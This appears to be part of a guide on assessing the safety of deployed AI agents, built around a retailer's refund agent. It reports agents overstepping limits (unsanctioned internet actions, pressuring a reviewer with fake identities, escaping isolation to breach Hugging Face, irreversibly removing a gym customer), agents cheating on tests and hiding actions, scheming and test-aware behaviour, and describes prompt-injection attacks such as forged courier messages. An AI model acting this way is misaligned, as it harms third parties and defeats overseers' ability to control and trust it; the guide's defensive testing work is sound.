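Even if the company instructs the agent never to delete logs, the agent might treat the insider's request to "clean up" as an exception, or stop following the instruction during a long task. In its OpenClaw case study, IMDA warns that safeguards in a prompt may be bypassed or "forgotten".

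If the agent's account does not have permission to change a log file, the operating system blocks any command the agent's software sends to delete it. The insider's wording makes no difference, because the permission check does not involve the model. The agencies advise running agents in isolated areas with no write access to logs, and requiring a person to approve any request to delete logs.

The same approach can limit an agent's autonomy. Bank of Singapore uses agents to draft memos on where a client's wealth came from. According to IMDA, each agent has one narrow task, such as extracting figures or checking a draft, and starts only when a fixed workflow triggers it. People make the decisions. Building the order of steps into the workflow is more reliable than asking an agent to follow that order.

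Some rules are too vague for software to enforce. A payment system can check whether a refund is below £200, but not whether a customer's description of a damaged lamp is believable. IMDA accepts that safeguards based on a model can work best for risks that are hard to define, such as harmful content. It advises adding monitoring or human review wherever a limit is less reliable. Instructions still help the agent do the job well, but the deployer should not depend on them to prevent the worst outcomes.

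### Isolating the agent

Permissions restrict what an agent can do with its tools, and isolation limits the damage if the agent, or an attacker who controls it, finds a way to act outside those restrictions. An isolated agent runs in its own environment, with access only to the networks and data it needs. IMDA recommends this particularly for risky tasks such as running code.

Isolation also protects other agents. In the agencies' support-ticket scenario, an attacker moved from the ticket agent to the agents that handled billing and refunds because the environment was poorly divided. The agencies recommend keeping high-risk agents in separate domains, so that an attacker who takes over one does not gain access to the rest.

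A vendor's agent is harder to isolate because it runs on the vendor's system. The deployer can still control what the agent connects to, as MSD does by confining such agents to the vendor's own platform by default. Each new connection, such as one to the company's email, then needs its own approval. Otherwise an employee could greatly enlarge the agent's action-space by clicking "connect".

Sending all of an agent's connections through a single checkpoint is a practical way to control them. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections. IMDA suggests using the MCP layer to log every request, filter out sensitive data and block servers that are not on an approved list. The checkpoint is useful only if the agent has no other route to its tools, so the assessor should try to reach a tool without going through it.

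### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

Security specialists often warn against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out, a combination they call the "lethal trifecta". An attacker can use prompt injection to make such an agent collect the private data and send it to them. Removing any one of the three should prevent this kind of theft.

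The rule is easy to remember and does not depend on detecting the attack, but many useful agents need all three. The refund agent reads strangers' emails, looks up orders and writes back, and so does almost any agent that handles customer service.

The rule also focuses on data theft. An agent with no private data could still delete files or make payments on an attacker's instructions. Some versions of the rule therefore count any change to another system as a "way out".

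It can also be hard to tell which tools can send data out. A web search, for example, sends the search terms to another company. The agencies warn that a compromised agent could use ordinary tools to leak data without anyone noticing.

The rule is probably most useful as a reminder to limit whichever of the three the agent needs. Stability Solutions, a blockchain company described in IMDA's framework, runs 26 internal agents with access to as much company information as possible. But Howard, its first agent for outsiders, can use only a selected set of data, and employees check outsiders' messages before Howard receives them.

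These restrictions are sensible, but other agents choose Howard's data, so a mistake by one of them could expose a trade secret. The choice of data will matter even more if the company stops checking messages, as it expects to do as Howard becomes more reliable.

The retailer can narrow two of the three by letting its agent open only the records of the customer who wrote, and reply only to the address on the order. If a hidden instruction then got the agent to reveal everything it could access, that customer would receive only their own details.

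### Checking permissions at every call

If a system checks an agent's permissions only at start-up, the agent may keep using a permission after a manager withdraws it. The agencies recommend checking every request through a central service while the agent runs. This adds a small delay, and the agent has to stop if the service fails.

Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, argues that checking only whether an agent may use a given tool is too narrow. The system should also check who authorised the action, for which task and on which record. An agent that may issue refunds, for instance, has no reason to refund one customer while answering another.

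An agent's permissions tend to grow because engineers grant extra access for urgent jobs and forget to remove it, or because new tools come with permissions that nobody examined. People are quick to complain when an agent lacks the access it needs to do its job, but rarely when it has too much.

The agencies advise deployers to prevent agents from changing their own permissions, to grant extra access only for the subtask that needs it, and to audit changes regularly. An assessor can compare the agent's current permissions with the approved list, and then with those it has used in the past three months. Unused permissions should be removed unless the owner can name a rare task that needs them, such as closing the year's accounts.

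### When an agent can do more than it should

Three incidents in the summer of 2026 show how agents can go beyond their tasks. Bhushan distinguishes agents that defeat the controls around them from agents that stay within those controls but use their access in ways nobody intended. Better isolation helps against the first kind, but for the second, the deployer has to narrow what it allows the agent to do.

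The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, gave agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused. The institute found no evidence of resulting harm, but said that in several cases it was only narrowly avoided.

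No agent broke out of its test environment. The institute had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had not told them to leave real people alone. It had also switched off the developers' misuse filters. It had judged open access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that decision soon enough as models improved.

The overall rate was 8%, but it varied widely between models. Nine of the ten runs involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, about a fifth of the 43 runs with that model. The other involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had 35 runs. The remaining five models took no such action in 44 runs. A deployer that changes its model therefore cannot assume the old limits are still tight enough.

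In some runs, a setup mistake led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules. The institute thinks near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break the rules, although agents also broke them in runs where they had what they needed to solve the challenge. It is wise to give every agent a permitted way to give up. The refund agent, for example, can pass an email to an employee.

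The institute urges caution about these results because the events were few, the conditions were unusual, and it is not yet clear how far the agent believed its actions were real. Still, its conclusion that containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries" is sound. An approved list of websites might not have been enough here, because some sites that offer downloads also let visitors post and submit code. The agents needed to read from those sites but not write to them.

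In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got past the controls meant to isolate them during an evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also reached other companies' systems, including one belonging to a Modal Labs customer. A monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI on 27 June to suspicious activity by its agents, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop.

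Isolation can fail, so a deployer should decide in advance what happens when an agent crosses a boundary. The agencies recommend rules that automatically reduce an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. The on-call employee would then have to justify restoring access, not interrupting the agent.

Most deployers do not run hacking tests, so an ordinary errand may be more relevant to them. In August 2026, ABC News reported that an Australian user had asked an agent to book a popular gym class. According to NDTV, he was trying out OpenClaw with Anthropic's Claude. The agent made unapproved changes in the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal.

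The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the intelligence agency that includes the Australian Cyber Security Centre, cited the case as an example of specification gaming, in which an agent achieves its goal in a way that defeats the user's intention. It advised individuals to use agents only for low-risk tasks. That advice might not have helped here, because booking a gym class seems low-risk. The problem was what the agent was able to do in the gym's system.

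This is one news report about one user, so it doesn't show how often such incidents happen, but it is still a warning to any business with a website. If the gym had properly enforced its booking rule on its own servers, the agent could not have broken it, whatever the user had asked for. The retailer should check its returns page for similar gaps, since customers may send their own agents.

### What tight limits cost

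Limits prevent some useful work. Stability Solutions gives its internal agents broad access so that they can coordinate across teams. For example, an agent can tell engineers who are planning an upgrade about a marketing campaign on the same day. An agent confined to engineering files could not do that. MSD's restriction on vendors' agents also rules out tasks that span two platforms.

Adding limits late can also delay work. After its incident, the UK AI Security Institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and could resume most evaluation work only around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The changes included tighter internet controls and live monitoring of tests.

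Some limits make an agent better at its job. Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company cited in IMDA's framework, built an agent that fills in security questionnaires. Early versions made mistakes because they drew on expired documents, so the company restricted the agent to current and relevant ones.

If limits are too tight, staff will find ways around them, perhaps by lending the agent an employee's password. A deployer can check for overly tight limits during a trial by counting the legitimate requests each one blocks. It should start with narrow access and widen it when the evidence supports it. The agencies also recommend this approach and advise reducing access again after failures.

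### The refund agent's limits

The retailer sets three main limits, all enforced by its payment, order and email systems rather than by the agent's instructions:

- The agent can refund no more than £200.
- It can issue no more than 30 refunds an hour, counting all copies of the agent together.
- It can open only the records of the customer whose email it is answering.

The payment system also rejects any refund over £50 unless an employee has approved it. The retailer's software, not the agent, applies fixed rules to identify smaller refunds that are unusual enough to need approval.

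The cap of 30 refunds an hour is based on the past year's records, in which the busiest hour had 24. Under this cap, the agent could wrongly pay out at most £1,500 an hour without approval. If all 30 refunds were for £200 and approvers accepted every one, the loss could reach £6,000 an hour.

The cap does less to limit the loss over a whole day. If the agent wrongly paid a £50 refund for each of the day's 400 emails, it would average about 17 refunds an hour, well below the cap. The loss could therefore still reach £20,000 a day unless staff stopped the agent sooner.

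Limiting the agent's access to records also prevents it from seeing whether the same person has already claimed a refund under another email address, which is the kind of error that approvers missed. The retailer adds a separate program to compare card numbers and delivery addresses across all customers, rather than giving the agent wider access. The program returns only "possible repeat claim" or "no match", and a possible match goes to an employee. Terminal 3's payroll agent similarly receives only reference numbers and general reasons for a problem.

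Customers who write from an address that is not on their order also have to wait for an employee. The retailer accepts that delay.

The assessor tests the limits by calling each tool directly with the agent's credentials, using orders that staff have placed. If the assessor instead asked the agent for a £250 refund and the model declined, the assessor would not learn whether the payment system would have blocked the refund.

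| Attempt | Result |
|---|---|
| Refund £250 in one payment | Blocked |
| Refund £150 twice on the same £300 order, with approval each time | Both paid |
| Refund £80 without an employee's approval | Blocked |
| Issue 31 refunds in an hour from two copies of the agent | The last one blocked |
| Open another customer's order | Blocked |
| Send order details to an address that is not on the order | Blocked |
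| Delete an entry from the payment log | Blocked |
| Give the agent's account a new permission | Blocked |

The agent fails the boundary check because its two £150 refunds together exceed the £200 limit. The retailer changes the limit to cover all refunds on an order, and the assessor repeats every attempt. This time the payment system blocks the second £150 refund and the other results stay the same, so the agent passes.

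## Testing whether the agent behaves safely

The payment system now stops the refund agent from paying more than £200, but it would still let the agent pay £40 to a customer who isn't entitled to it. The safety criterion covers what the agent does inside its boundaries. Meeting it requires realistic tests with pass marks set in advance.

The deployer first has to define a harmful action, or people will argue afterwards about whether each action was harmful. The retailer counts an action as harmful if the agent requests a refund that the retailer does not owe or sends one customer's details to somebody else. A refund request counts even if an approver or a payment limit would have stopped it, because the test measures the agent's behaviour. Wrongly refusing a refund counts as a failed task rather than a harmful action, because the customer can complain and an employee can correct the mistake.

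### The test plan

It makes sense to test the agent on ordinary work before testing it against attacks. An agent that cannot handle everyday emails is not ready for an attack, and one that never does anything would resist every attack but be useless.

| Stage | Example for the refund agent | A pass | How the test goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks | A random sample of the past year's emails | The right decision, or a sensible handover to an employee | Staff choose tidy emails |
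| Edge cases | An order paid partly by gift card, or returned on the last permitted day | The agent follows the written policy | The policy has no answer, so nobody can mark the result |
| Forbidden requests | A customer asks for a neighbour's order details | The agent refuses | The tester asks once, politely, and gives up |
| Hostile content | An email hides an instruction to refund the order in full | The agent deals with the real request and ignores the instruction | The tester uses only well-known attacks |
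| Tool failures | The courier's tracking service does not respond | The agent tries again, then hands over | Nothing ever breaks in the test environment |
| Repeated runs | The agent handles the same email ten times | The same decision each time | One lucky run counts as a pass |

Teams often don't test for tool failures because tools are usually more reliable in a test environment than in real use. Suppose the payment tool sends £40 but times out before confirming it. An agent that tries again pays twice, and the £80 total is still within the limit for one order. The assessor has to cause such faults deliberately, including cases where a tool returns a wrong answer instead of an error.

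Repeated runs are necessary because a model's output varies by chance. If the agent mishandles a particular email 10% of the time, a single run will miss the fault nine times out of ten. Ten runs have a 65% chance of exposing it, and it takes 29 to reach 95%.

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 40 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tests for comparing models or agents. None had reliability as its main subject, and none tested whether an agent loses its safety instructions when software condenses a long conversation to save space, although this has already happened in live use. The refund agent starts afresh with every email, so it is less exposed to this failure than an assistant that works on one task all day.

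### What to measure

One email can produce four different results. Suppose a customer claims £40 for a late parcel, and the email contains a hidden instruction to reveal other orders. The agent pays the £40, which the retailer owes, so the task succeeds. It also ignores the hidden instruction, so it resists the injection. But it breaks the retailer's policy by never checking the delivery date, and it fails on tool use by calling the tracking tool with the wrong order number. A single score of "pass" would hide these two faults, which will eventually cost money.

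An agent can complete a task and still violate safety policies along the way. Li and colleagues describe a benchmark of 375 web tasks with safety policies attached, on which agents completed tasks within the policies less than two-thirds as often as they completed them at all.

AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, plants hostile instructions in simulated email, banking and travel tools. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, a version in a public library of tests, reports task success without an attack, task success during an attack, and whether the agent carried out the attacker's goal. These need separate figures because, as *SecOPD* (2026) points out, an agent can complete both the customer's task and the attacker's in the same run.

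A defence can also make an agent safer by making it less useful. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a filter called PIGuard cut the success rate of a standard attack on the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro from under 10% to zero, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 89.5% to 54.4%. Attacks generated by AutoDojo still worked 8.2% of the time. *Render Before Reading* (2026) reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 under its default instructions, partly because the agent often put off unclear payments.

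Assessors should judge the agent by what changed in the order, payment and email systems, not by its closing message. They should also record failed attempts. If the agent tries to refund £250 and the payment system blocks it, the customer gets nothing, but the agent still behaved badly and might try £190 next time.

Someone also has to read the transcripts, because an agent can reach the right result by cheating. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 1,518 runs in which 22 models attempted hacking challenges. Under the ordinary instructions, 37.1% of passes involved cheating, such as looking up the published solution. Excluding these passes lowered the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%. A refund agent could cheat similarly by marking difficult emails as "resolved".

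Software can help review transcripts, but it misses things. UK AISI, the security institute behind the 122 hacking runs, uses an AI monitor to find cheating and treats the resulting rates as minimums. NIST gives a similar warning about its own transcript review. Questioning the agent is no substitute for reviewing its transcripts. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that the five models the institute tested, when questioned afterwards, called their conduct wrong less than half the time.

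### Why the whole system needs testing

A vendor's safety results usually describe only the model, but the rest of the agent also affects how it behaves.

Attack success rates can differ between versions of the same test. In AgentDojo's original results, attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded 47.7% of the time. In the Inspect Evals version, which runs the model with different surrounding software, they succeeded 31.4% of the time. Other differences between the versions may explain some of the gap, and the model is old, but a buyer who saw only one figure would have been misled.

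The choice of model sometimes matters far more than the surrounding software. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) tested models in more than one agent framework. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 9.5% of the time in one framework and 12.5% in another, while those on GPT-5.4 succeeded about 58% and 59% of the time.

How a deployer words the task can also affect how often attacks succeed. In AutoDojo's banking tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash, attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time when the user fully specified the task, and 66.7% when the user left the choice of action to the agent. "Deal with this email" is an open task, so the retailer should expect its agent to be easier to mislead than one that only fills in a fixed form.

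Few vendors publish tests of the complete agent. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined public information about 30 widely used agents up to the end of 2025 and invited the companies to correct the findings. They found no internal safety results for 25 of the agents and no information about outside testing for 23. Only four had a published safety report on the agent itself.

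The missing results may exist, because Staufer and colleagues counted what companies had published and did not test the agents. Some vendors may have published more since. A deployer cannot rely on a test it has never seen, so it should ask the vendor for the results. If the vendor sends a security certificate instead, the deployer should treat the agent as untested. According to the index, business platforms tend to define safety as compliance and data security, and checking those would not show whether an agent pays the wrong people.

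Even a willing vendor could not test the agent on the retailer's behalf, because the vendor has never seen the retailer's returns policy or customer emails.

### What current measurements show

The newest public comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026. One of its 17 benchmarks measures the share of runs in which agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged across 25 scenarios. Of the 20 models covered, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%.

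*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the other end of the range, 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The scenarios run in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent had to free up storage space. It deleted a large file that another team was using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

That is close to the faults a deployer worries about, and the scores vary enough to affect which model to buy. Small differences between scores are less useful. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a margin of error from 1.2% to 7.8%. It clearly cheats less than Gemini 3.8 Flash in these scenarios, but its rank among the leading models could change with another set of runs. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers cannot train on them, but this also prevents deployers from checking how closely the items resemble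 their own work. The company also sells private evaluations to developers, though Faisal reports that it pays for the public ones itself.

The models rank differently on prompt injection, where Google's newest models are among the strongest. A deployer should therefore look for the benchmark closest to its main risk rather than the "safest" model.

*On Task, Off Track* (2026) shows how much injection results depend on the attacker's goal. It compared standard AgentDojo attacks, which try to get the agent to do something unrelated to its real task, with attacks whose goal resembles that task. The table gives success rates for five of the seven models tested.

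| Model | Unrelated goal, one attempt | Similar goal, one attempt | Similar goal, within three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.7% | 3.4% | 7.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.0% | 5.4% | 10.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.5% | 6.2% | 16.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 13.7% | 32.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2.2% | 16.4% | 32.2% |

The first column would reassure most buyers, but the other two are more relevant to a refund agent. A dishonest customer wants the agent to do its normal job of issuing refunds, but to give one that is too large or undeserved.

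### Whether safety benchmarks agree

In May 2026, Li and colleagues ran 12 models through four safety benchmarks and found little agreement in how the benchmarks ranked them. One benchmark measured whether models carry out harmful requests, two measured susceptibility to prompt injection, and one measured whether models break rules under pressure to meet a target. Agreement between the rankings was 0.10, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). If the benchmarks all measured one general quality called safety, their rankings should have been roughly the same.

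That figure is probably too low. It relies on AgentDojo results in which every attack succeeded against GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whereas *On Task, Off Track* found attack success rates below 1% for later models from the same three companies. The AgentDojo results also make Grok 4.20 appear the safest, although it was the worst model on two of the other benchmarks. Li and colleagues attribute the successful attacks to capable models following all instructions, including injected ones. A simpler explanation is that the AgentDojo column is reversed. *Render Before Reading* explains that AgentDojo's "security" check registers a success when the agent carries out the attacker's goal, so anyone who took a high score to mean a safe agent would reverse the results. Reversing the column in the published table raises the agreement to roughly 0.5.

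Some disagreement remains after that correction. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 both had unsafe scores of 6% on refusing harmful requests. Under pressure to meet a target, Gemini broke the rules in 45% of runs and Claude in 12%. A model that refuses harmful requests may still break rules to meet its employer's target, so an agent with a target for clearing the inbox needs to be tested under that kind of pressure.

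The review also found that 34 of the 40 benchmarks use simplified simulations, and that 24 report safety but not whether the agent could do the job. A deployer can use benchmarks to choose which models to try, but it needs to test its own system before deciding whether to deploy it.

### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose the refund agent takes no harmful action in 300 tests. Its true failure rate could still be above zero, because rare failures might simply not have come up. If the true rate is p, the chance of a clean result in all n tests is:

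- (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1% and n at 300, this comes to 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A failure rate above 1% would therefore produce 300 clean tests less than 5% of the time, so 300 clean tests give a 95% upper bound of 1% on the failure rate. The true rate may be far lower than this bound, but 300 tests are too few to establish that.

A handy approximation for clean results is:

- 95% upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ number of tests

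The table shows what this means for a retailer that receives 400 emails a day.

| Clean tests | 95% upper bound | Harmful actions a day, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 23 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 4 |
| 600 | 0.5% | 2 |
| 1,200 | 0.25% | 1 |

Many published comparisons use about 50 tests, which can be too few to tell safe models apart. On one of the injection benchmarks in Li and colleagues' study, 10 of the 12 models resisted all 50 attacks. The study's formula puts the upper limit on the true attack success rate for each of these models at 7%, so the benchmark could not show which of the ten was safest.

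A single harmful action in 1,200 tests raises the bound from 0.25% to about 0.4%, or 1.6 harmful actions a day. The retailer would need about 1,900 tests in total, with no further failures, to bring the bound back to one a day.

The arithmetic works only if the tests are independent and resemble live work. Three shortcuts break it:

- **Repeating the same emails.** Thirty emails run ten times each make 300 runs, but if the agent's mistakes depend mainly on the email, the evidence is closer to 30 tests, which gives a bound of nearly 10%.
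- **Choosing the emails by hand.** Edge cases are good at finding faults, but they don't belong in this count because they do not arrive in those proportions.
- **Trying again until the agent passes.** An agent that really does fail once a day has a 5% chance of getting through 1,200 tests cleanly. If the team makes four attempts, with changes that fix nothing, the chance that at least one succeeds is 19%.

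The assumption also fails when agents share memory or records, because one run can influence the next. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. When agents saw that a teammate's cheating had been accepted, 94% cheated too. When they saw that an AI reviewer had rejected it, 34% still cheated. In such a system, 300 clean runs might be followed by 300 bad ones after a single bad example. The assessor should clear the memory between tests when estimating a failure rate, then run a separate test in which the shared memory already contains a bad example.

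### Why attackers break the arithmetic

A failure rate describes how often the agent fails on emails that arrive more or less at random, but attackers look for wording that works and then reuse it.

*The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes an outside firm's test of Anthropic's coding agent, in which 72 attack scenarios, run ten times each, never succeeded. If those were 720 independent samples of what the agent would face, the upper bound on the attack success rate would be about 0.4%. A security researcher then devised a new attack that worked roughly 60% to 80% of the time, on a small sample. The firm's test had correctly measured resistance to its 72 scenarios, which did not include the new attack.

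Attackers can also succeed by trying repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, a hundred attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success, and sending a hundred emails costs almost nothing. Gray Swan (2025) reports that in a contest it ran with the UK institute in spring 2025, participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and succeeded 62,000 times, or about 3% of the time. Models have improved since, but repeated attempts still worked in a later contest. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5, the model with the lowest attack success rate, rarely carried out a harmful action, yet contestants succeeded against it at least once on 13 of 37 target behaviours.

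Injection tests are still worth running because they find faults that the deployer can fix and show whether a new version is easier to mislead than the old one. But they cannot support a claim such as "at most one successful attack a day". It is safer to assume that somebody will eventually find an attack that works, and that the agent's boundaries will then determine how much harm it does.

### Agents that recognise a test

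An agent may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. The clues can be as simple as a customer called "Test User", an order numbered 00001, or a payment system that never contacts a bank. The agent might be more careful because it appears to be observed, or more reckless because the money appears not to be real.

The deliberate version of this problem is deceptive alignment, in which an agent behaves well during evaluation but pursues a different aim in deployment. Li and colleagues find that tests for it in realistic settings remain limited. One study in their review found that more supervision could raise the rate of scheming, or covertly working against the people in charge, by up to 25%, so supervision is not a reliable fix.

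An agent may behave differently if it can tell a test from live work. A test that finds no harmful actions therefore supports a bound on their rate only for conditions that the agent cannot distinguish from live work. A harmful action in a test still shows that the agent is capable of it, even if the rate would be different in live use. Tests of the payment limits are unaffected, because those limits do not depend on the model.

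A deployer can reduce the doubt by making the tests harder to recognise. The retailer replays real past emails, with the personal details changed consistently, in a copy of its systems that records payments without sending them. To check whether signs of a test change the agent's decisions, it also runs 100 claims twice, once in this realistic form and once with obvious signs of a test. The agent remarks on the signs in 9 of the 100 obvious tests but makes the same decision both times for 99 of the 100 claims.

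This is only mildly reassuring, because the agent might have recognised both versions as tests and mentioned it only in some cases. If its decisions had differed between the two versions, the retailer would have had to disregard the results of the obvious tests and doubt those of the realistic ones. Only live use removes the problem completely, which is one reason to release an agent in stages.

### When the results expire

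Some changes to the agent void all its test results, while others leave part of the evidence intact.

| Change | What the deployer must repeat |
|---|---|
| A new model, or a new version of the same one | Every behaviour test |
| An edit to the agent's instructions | Every behaviour test, though the payment limits need no retest |
| A new tool or wider permissions | Every behaviour test, plus the boundary tests |
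| Different work, such as a new product range or the Christmas rush | The failure-rate test, on a sample of the new emails |
| A new logo on emails that ordinary code adds after the agent has finished | Nothing |

Model upgrades often improve behaviour, but a deployer cannot assume that they will. Faisal reports cheating rates of 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 and 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, so upgrading from the first to the second would have reduced cheating, and going back to the older model during an outage would have increased it again. The agent should call a fixed version of the model, so that the test results do not go out of date without the deployer noticing.

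Repeating every test after an edit to the instructions is justified because small edits can have surprising effects. Kouremetis added increasingly strict warnings against cheating to the instructions for the hacking challenges. On average, the share of runs with cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but the warnings increased it in four of the 22 models. Removing a tool can matter as much as changing the instructions. In another study that Li and colleagues review, removing one tool cut an agent's rate of scheming from 59% to 3%.

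Few teams will run 1,200 tests after every change of wording, so a practical compromise is to collect edits and release them together, say once a month. A short set of tests can reject a bad edit within minutes, but passing it does not restore the old bound.

### The refund agent's results

The retailer wants to be confident that the agent takes no more than one harmful action a day on ordinary email. It chose that limit because complaints from the past year suggest that its employees make about two such mistakes a day. To show that the agent meets the limit, the retailer needs it to handle 1,200 test emails, or three days' worth, without a harmful action. Most of the work is marking the results, which takes about 40 hours at two minutes an email.

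It also runs the fairness test, sending 200 claims in both fluent and broken English. An outside tester writes the injection attempts, because the agent's developers would tend to try attacks they had already thought of. The retailer sets every pass mark before the first run.

| Test | Pass mark | First version | Changed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 random past emails | No harmful actions | 0 | 0 |
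| The same emails | At least 80% settled correctly without a handover | 86% | 85% |
| 100 edge cases | At least 90 follow the written policy | 93 | 94 |
| 100 forbidden requests | None granted | 0 | 0 |
| 500 injection attempts | At most 10 harmful actions, none of which reveals another customer's details | 31 | 6 |
| 60 tool failures | No harmful actions | 7 | 0 |
| 50 emails, ten runs each | The same decision every time for at least 45 | 46 | 47 |
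| 200 claims in fluent and broken English | An approval gap of less than 5 percentage points, allowing for chance | Passed | Passed |

The first version fails the tests for injection and tool failures, for related reasons. When the tracking service does not respond, the agent sometimes assumes that the parcel is lost and requests a refund. Most of the successful injections use a forged courier message pasted into the customer's email. The retailer changes the payment system so that a refund for a lost parcel needs either a matching record from the courier or an employee's approval, and explains the new rule in the agent's instructions.

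That edit invalidates the first 1,200 clean results, because they came from a version that won't be deployed. The retailer draws 1,200 new emails, has the tester write new attacks, and repeats all the tests. In the fairness test, the changed version's approval rate is 1.5 percentage points higher for claims in fluent English than for claims in broken English. Allowing for chance, the true gap could be as large as just under 5 points, so the agent narrowly passes.

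The changed version meets every pass mark, so the agent passes the safety check. However, a dishonest customer who found one of the six successful injections could use it on every order. Refunds go back to the card used to pay, so the customer would get up to £50 of free goods per order without an employee's approval. The retailer records this as a remaining risk, separately from the bound of one harmful action a day.

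## Checking that the agent's actions can be explained

The refund agent may still take up to one harmful action a day on ordinary email, and some customers will dispute decisions that were correct. Someone at the retailer then has to explain what the agent did, which can mean three different things:

- **Reconstruction:** What did the agent read and do?
- **Attribution:** Which part of the system caused the mistake?
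- **Reasons:** What actually drove the agent's decision?

When staff ask an agent to explain its actions, its reply can seem to answer all three questions but be wrong on every one. A deployer should ask each question separately, because some are much easier to answer than others.

### What a log has to hold

Reconstructing what an agent did depends on the log. The agent's own identity links each entry to one agent and one run, but the entries also need enough detail for someone to follow the case.

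| What to record | In the refund agent's log | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The customer's email, the agent's instructions and anything from memory | Nobody can tell whether the agent misread a request or received a false one |
| Tool calls and results | The parcel number sent to the courier, and the courier's answer | A bad lookup looks the same as a bad decision |
| Permissions | The token for each payment, with its order, amount and expiry time | Nobody can tell whether the agent had the authority to pay |
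| Approvals | Who approved the payment, when, and what their screen showed | The approver and the developers blame each other |
| Versions | The model, instructions and tools in use | Staff investigate a version that no longer runs |
| Outcome | The payment system's own record | The log shows a request, but not whether any money moved |

Developers can easily leave an agent's inputs out of its logs, because people usually complain about outputs. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed 184 failed runs whose logs held only the agents' outputs. They concluded that in at least 21% of these runs, a developer could not reliably find the cause of the failure.

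The software around the model should write the log, because an agent that reports its own actions may leave some out. The agent should not be able to edit the log, and neither should its developers, who may want to hide embarrassing entries. One safeguard is to add to each entry a short code calculated from the previous entry, so that the codes no longer match if someone changes an old entry. This works only if someone else keeps a copy of the latest code, because otherwise a person with full access could recalculate all the codes.

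A complete log can still be hard to use. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that agents' logs are often huge, repetitive and loosely structured. This is partly because the model receives the whole history again at each step, so a run of six steps may record the same email six times. For the retailer's 400 emails a day, that would come to about 876,000 model inputs a year, which are cheap to store but may be hard to search for the relevant one.

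It helps to store each item once and give every run an index entry with the order number, decision and amount. An assessor can test the index by asking someone to find a run from only the customer's name and a rough date.

An organisation's logs also cover only its own systems. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that agents from different organisations can fail together in ways that no single organisation's controls can address. If the courier began answering tracking requests with its own agent, the retailer's log would record the answer but not how the courier's agent reached it. The retailer would need a contract that gives it access to the courier's records.

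### Tracing a failure to its cause

Ordinary software often stops with an error message where it fails. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that an agent can instead carry on and produce a wrong result at the end.

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng et al., 2026) gives an example in which several agents count the films that appear in two rankings. One agent retrieves the correct table at step 12, but another overlooks the film *Demon Slayer* at step 16. Step 16 is the one to fix, although the error becomes visible at step 19, when the answer is given as five instead of six.

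Researchers have tried to automate the diagnosis of failures by giving a language model the log of a failed run and asking which agent and which step caused the failure. Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, contains 184 such runs. In the original tests, the best methods identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the exact step 14.2% of the time.

Later methods do better. Deng and colleagues first map how each step uses information from earlier ones, then trace errors through the map. *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) works backwards from a user's complaint, or from a description of the failure if nobody complained. Chen and colleagues built a benchmark of 220 failures with full logs.

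| Test | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, original tests | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues, outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Chen and colleagues, full logs | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Jiang and colleagues, shorter Who&When runs, average of five models | Not reported | 44.0% |
| Jiang and colleagues, longer Who&When runs, average of five models | Not reported | 26.9% |
| Deng and colleagues, all Who&When runs, best model | 72.3% | 52.7% |
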